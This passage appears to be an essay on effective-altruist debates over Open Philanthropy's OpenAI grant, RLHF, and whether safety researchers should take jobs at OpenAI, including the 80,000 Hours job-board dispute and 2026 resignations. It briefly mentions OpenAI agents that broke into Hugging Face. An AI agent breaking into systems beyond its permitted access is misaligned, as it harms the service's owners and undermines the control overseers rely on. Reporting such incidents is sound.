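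The missing review matters for the argument about blame. One of Fowler's critics called his post scapegoating and recommended the "blameless postmortem", which Google's engineers use after an outage. They assume that everyone acted in good faith, so that people will be honest about what went wrong. Another commenter replied that this works inside a company, where a manager can order an investigation, and asked who could order one into Karnofsky.

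Both had a point. Banning people for one bad outcome would discourage funders from making bold bets, especially as nobody gets punished for the good grants they never made. But even a blameless approach requires a review, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published one. An account of what the funder learned from inside OpenAI would be particularly useful. When someone raised the company's non-disparagement agreements with Karnofsky in 2022, he replied that he had not signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them. He had left the board by then, but as a critic in Fowler's thread noted, he could have asked people who were still there.

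### Help other than money

Several people thought that the focus on the grant distracted from the much larger contribution that effective altruists and safety researchers had made by working at OpenAI. One EA Forum user, who considered the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made, estimated that these employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The user thought their presence was probably still good on balance, because of their safety work and influence. People in the same discussion were arguing over whether the grant had sped up the race by 0.001% or 0.1%, which over ten years comes to about an hour or about four days. If the estimate for employees is even roughly right, the grant hardly matters by comparison, except to the extent that it encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI.

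The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Leike and others developed from 2017. People compare pairs of a model's answers and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73%. Developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

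A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives, which often isn't what the user wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made such models follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT came out later that year.

One LessWrong commenter held Christiano, Leike and Leike's team more responsible than OpenAI's executives for what followed. The commenter argued that the researchers turned to language models because they expected RLHF to work well on them, and that it was "extremely predictable" that Altman would use the success to raise money for more researchers and compute. The second claim is more convincing than the first. OpenAI's early GPT models came from separate work on training with large amounts of text, and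 the company would probably have scaled them up without RLHF. But RLHF did a lot to turn them into a product that millions of people wanted, and the product attracted investment and competitors.

Christiano defended the work on LessWrong in early 2023. He argued that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study where it fails, for example when people can no longer tell whether an answer is good. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI only a little, since companies had strong reasons to make their models useful and would have found a way. This is plausible, but if others would soon have invented RLHF anyway, safety researchers can also claim less credit for its benefits.

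### Since 2024

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have publicly reassessed the grant, even when the trial over Musk's claims put OpenAI's early funding back in the news. The court dismissed those claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

The funder has recently taken a different approach to OpenAI by paying for outside scrutiny. It supports Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is more than OpenAI received. The funding isn't fully independent of the industry, because Stan also reported that the next wave of it depends on the stock market listings of AI companies. Shlegeris, who defended the 2017 grant, leads Redwood, which relies on the same funder.

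Karnofsky evidently still believes in working from inside an AI company, though the one he has joined is Anthropic, not OpenAI. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the EA career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he argued that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to copy, trying out policies that governments could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do.

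Christiano joined OpenAI's board two years after Fowler had wanted him kept away from such decisions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining, he wrote, because OpenAI could make a large difference if it "rises to the occasion". He said that by joining he was not endorsing the company's safety practices, and he asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

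## Should safety researchers work at OpenAI?

Karnofsky and Christiano had unusual influence when they joined AI companies. Most readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum were deciding whether to apply for an ordinary job at OpenAI. Many consulted the job board of 80,000 Hours, a charity that lists roles it considers high-impact. The board still listed OpenAI jobs after the exodus, and the debate over removing them covered most of the reasons for and against working there.

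### The advice before the exodus

In its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the charity 80,000 Hours had recommended the leading companies as places to gain career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful later. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that working at one could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

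An EA Forum user called Remmelt had been objecting to 80,000 Hours listing OpenAI jobs since May 2023, according to his account in the comments on Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). He emailed the charity's staff to complain that OpenAI's push to build ever larger models had led Google and others to copy it, and that the job board didn't warn applicants about this. He thought some of the listed jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support. The staff referred him to their articles, removed one listing and eventually stopped replying. They removed one more when he made his case publicly in February 2024.

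### Raemon's case and the reply

On 3 July 2024 Raemon, who helps to run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He wrote that the company had given its Superalignment team far less compute than it had promised and had used secret agreements to silence people who left. Toner had described Altman misleading OpenAI's board about the company's safety processes and his ownership of its startup fund. Several former employees, some in private, had said that the safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

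Raemon also pointed to two waves of departures by safety researchers, around the start of 2021 and in 2024. Like Mowshowitz, he gave little weight to the silence of people who had probably signed the exit agreement. Since others had openly lost confidence in the company, he concluded that a well-meaning insider could not improve OpenAI much.

He thought someone might still do good at OpenAI if they could work well with its leaders without adopting their views, and could distinguish research that helps with existential safety from research that mostly improves the next product. But he thought few people had these skills, and that a job board was a poor way to find them.

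Raemon admitted that he had no decisive argument against listing security jobs, but he wanted them removed too, to put pressure on a company that he thought had exploited effective altruists. Ben Millwood doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry about the removal, and Raemon agreed that effective altruists had no bargaining power. The case for removal therefore depended on how the listings affected their readers.

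Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied the same day. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety, and had already limited the company's listings to information security and direct safety work. But he did not see a listing as an endorsement of the employer. He argued that even a reckless company would want to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and that the world was better off if they didn't leak. He also thought safety research at OpenAI could be very important even if the researchers had little power and had to "play second fiddle to capabilities work".

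### Whether the safety jobs were real

Raemon asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI labeled a job "alignment" when the work had little to do with it. His example was an opening on the Alignment Science team, which sought people eager to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". He estimated a 60% chance that this was closer to a capabilities job with a token mention of alignment.

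Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team, whose task was to make AI systems follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise them directly. He did not expect such descriptions to be "straightforward lies". He would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI gave it a goal less focused on safety.

Raemon took the compute promise as evidence that OpenAI's written statements were worth little. That evidence was weaker than he thought, because OpenAI had worded the promise loosely. He also cited its decision to allow military customers, but withdrew the example after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had never promised to refuse them. Raemon's better argument was that OpenAI could sincerely use the word "alignment" for work that makes current models more useful, and an outsider would struggle to tell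 whether that work was also good preparation for superintelligence.

Raemon posted the same piece on LessWrong, where some commenters quantified their doubts. Elizabeth thought there was about a zero probability that OpenAI had a "genuine safety role", which she defined as one in which any qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities. Another commenter was 55% confident that a job OpenAI called "safety" had much to do with existential safety, and 25% confident that it did more good than harm for existential safety. The commenter would have gone above 55% for a role that OpenAI explicitly tied to superalignment. A critic thought 55% was too low for any role that appeared to be about existential safety.

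These figures are estimates of different things. If only jobs concerned with existential safety can do net good, the second commenter's numbers imply a 45% chance that such a job does net good (0.25 / 0.55). That commenter would therefore have had serious doubts about taking the job even if OpenAI had described it accurately.

The critic pointed to a recent OpenAI paper on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and another on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check. The critic said that people who joined OpenAI to do such research had hardly ever been moved to other work against their will. Someone else had heard of employees under heavy pressure to make their safety work useful for products.

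Elizabeth then revised her view, crediting Buck Shlegeris with showing her that she had confused producing useful safety research with making OpenAI's own products safer. She now accepted that OpenAI might fund research that helped others, but saw less than a 5% chance that it would slow production by 20% or more to reduce existential risk. Nothing since has proved her wrong, as OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 took up only about 7% of the year and the first was partial.

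She also explained how a safety researcher might drift into capabilities work without being told to. The boundary between safety and capabilities is often unclear, and an employee surrounded by well-paid colleagues who believe in the company has many reasons to give way on borderline cases. A friend of hers had thought hard about their work at OpenAI and decided it was good alignment research. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is a single second-hand story, but published papers cannot rule out the danger it describes. They do show that some of the jobs involved real safety research.

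### If someone else would take the job

JackM argued on the EA Forum that OpenAI would fill these jobs anyway, so it was better for them to go to people who cared about safety. This is an argument from replaceability, which considers what would happen if the next candidate took the job instead.

Suppose an applicant would do an amount of good *v* in the job (negative if they would do harm), and the next candidate would do *w*. If *p* is the chance that OpenAI would otherwise hire that candidate rather than leave the job unfilled, accepting the job adds *v* − *pw*. In a capabilities job, two good engineers would do much the same work. With invented values of −10 for *v*, −9 for *w* and 0.9 for *p*, accepting adds −1.9. Replaceability makes the harm much smaller, but taking the job is still bad unless the next candidate would do distinctly more damage than the applicant.

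In a real safety job, a person's motives affect what they choose to study and when they object. If the applicant would do 10 units of good and the next candidate 5, accepting the job adds 5. JackM's argument is therefore much stronger for real safety jobs than for jobs mislabelled as safety work, but it doesn't show which kind OpenAI was offering.

Raemon expected a typical recruit to do slight harm, close to zero because someone else would otherwise take the job. He reasoned that OpenAI was good at hiring, so an offer was evidence that the applicant would be a little better than the next person at work he considered harmful. 80,000 Hours used the same reasoning when it updated its career review in August 2024. It added that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, so some of a new recruit's work would not otherwise get done. In the capabilities example,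 lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the harm from 1.9 to 5.5.

JackM also thought that even a small chance of changing OpenAI from within could justify trying, because success "could mean everything". 80,000 Hours was more cautious and advised readers not to make influencing a company's culture a main reason for joining.

### What readers take a listing to mean

Barnes's distinction between listing a job and endorsing the employer makes sense, and Jeff Kaufman defended it. A harmful organisation can have a job where the right person would do a lot of good. But Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would miss the distinction, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good with their careers. He proposed one section for employers the charity was happy to endorse and another for all other potentially useful jobs. He would have changed his mind if a survey found that fewer than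 10% of users took a listing as a partial endorsement.

Nobody in the thread had such a survey. Another user, Yonatan Cale, said that he and other effective altruists had regularly treated the board as a path to impact despite its disclaimers. A slogan above the listings also described the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems", so Cotton-Barratt was probably right about how people read them.

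Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails if it cannot give bad ratings. He recalled the harm done when people trusted what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Habryka drafted a notice that compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to reduce the harm from its cigarettes. Cotton-Barratt preferred gentler wording, partly out of courtesy and partly because he was less sure that OpenAI's work was harmful.

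Elizabeth did not think any disclaimer on 80,000 Hours' listings would work. A warning might even make a job look more valuable, since readers would assume the charity had a good reason to list something so dangerous. She also doubted that anyone who needed the listing to think of applying to OpenAI, the most publicised AI company in the world, would contribute much to safety there. Someone who was unsure might apply only because the listing seemed to carry the charity's approval.

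Kaufman eventually conceded much of this. He was not convinced that the safety listings would improve anyone's plans, though he saw little harm in them. Elizabeth made an exception for information security, since a skilled security engineer might never have considered OpenAI. Barnes's case was also strongest for security jobs, because protecting a model from theft is useful whatever the company's motives. Together, these arguments favour keeping the security listings and dropping the alignment ones, but 80,000 Hours kept both.

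### What 80,000 Hours changed

When Raemon posted, the 80,000 Hours job board described OpenAI as "a leading AI research and product company" and mentioned only that it was in the news over its safety work. Peter Barnett, another commenter, thought this was far too positive if it referred to the exodus. On LessWrong, a community organiser named Linda said she might stop recommending 80,000 Hours until it put warning labels on its job board.

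On 5 July Barnes added that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI, but not necessarily others. By 8 August he had changed "recommend" to "post" and "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm", and added a note about OpenAI's "HR practices". The note linked to a Washington Post article about clauses that stopped employees from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, would have preferred a link to Piper's report on the threat to vested equity, because that threat was what he would warn a friend about.

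80,000 Hours substantially updated its career review that month too. It kept its overall recommendation at "it's complicated" and advised against most work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. It warned that colleagues might change a person's mind for bad reasons, that high pay makes it hard to quit, and that an employer might try to restrict what people do after they leave. It also noted that people could now do safety work in many more places outside the companies. It still considered the career capital from working at the companies among the best available to people who want to work in AI safety.

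By March 2026, 80,000 Hours had a blunter warning on its job-board page for OpenAI. It said it had concerns about the company's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. The same page listed 30 openings in safety, policy and security. 80,000 Hours explained that OpenAI might create AGI within the next decade, in which case such work could be extremely important, and it invited anyone with an offer to ask for advice. Raemon never got the removal he wanted, but the warning was fairly close to the one Habryka had drafted, though it left out his reference to tobacco.

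### Staying inside or speaking out

If the people who worry most about AI refuse to join these companies or quit them, the remaining staff will be less worried on average. Some forum users thought this so dangerous that they wanted safety-minded people to join even capabilities teams, where they could influence colleagues and report what they saw. A commenter in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* took a milder position, writing that researchers with other good options should avoid purely ceremonial jobs. But the commenter thought it was useful for some of them to know what was happening inside, and far from obvious that safety research there was ceremonial.

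The opposing worry is that safety researchers at OpenAI mainly help the company. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter compared them to an environmental manager at BP. Cleaning up oil spills is good in itself, but it also improves BP's image and weakens the case for regulating the company. Another commenter accepted all of this but thought the comparison didn't settle the question, because both cases had considerations on each side.

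The exodus is evidence against the hope that safety researchers can influence OpenAI from inside. If Sutskever and Leike could not get the compute they wanted, a junior recruit would probably do no better. But Leike's warning carried weight only because he had led the team, which shows the value of having worked there. One LessWrong commenter thought that Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying.

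Some writers oppose taking any job at a leading AI company, even in safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me: Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, an EA Forum post, argues that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make those machines safe. It says that people who plan to join and do only safety work have misunderstood the companies' incentives. Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told employees who hoped to influence their company that they were "deluded" and should quit. 80,000 Hours accepts a weaker form of the claim that these jobs corrupt people when it warns about the influence of colleagues. The strong form is hard to test, since someone corrupted by money and prestige may look just like someone who has changed their mind for good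 reasons.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". In his statement, reprinted in Andy Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he said he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to Fortune (2026), he called on other researchers to follow him. His decision was easier to justify than those of the people who left safety jobs on OpenAI's Superalignment team, because he was giving up capabilities work, which 80,000 Hours already advised most people to avoid.

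Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his reply to Coxon that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. He therefore agreed with Coxon about much of the danger but not about what an employee should do. Joe Benton took a third option, leaving Anthropic's safety team to scrutinise AI companies from outside at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

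Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a broader appeal on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought safety work at the companies was doing too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He wrote that he had himself played down warnings about AI for years because he loved his research. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to try to build AI that is safe by design, and to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. This gives him an interest in the outcome, but it also means that some of the people who leave could continue their work there.

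By November the argument was called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It holds that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and explain why to the media and governments. Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, opposed making this the main strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thought it obvious that quitting and raising the alarm works. Coxon's resignation gives him some support. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported a surge of public attention in the following days, but they also credited AI chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Public attention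 also does not by itself slow AI development.

Mowshowitz noted that Alexander still supported a global pause, and thought the two of them differed less in practice than it seemed. Alexander also wanted to keep a fallback open, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the more responsible companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they could, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when a less careful rival was about to catch up. Buterin objected that people who simply want their own side to win have in effect the same plan.

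Alexander's fallback gives safety-minded people a reason to work at a leading company only if they trust it to use its lead for safety. The refused compute requests and the 2024 departures make it hard to trust OpenAI to do that, so someone could accept his whole argument and still turn down a job there.
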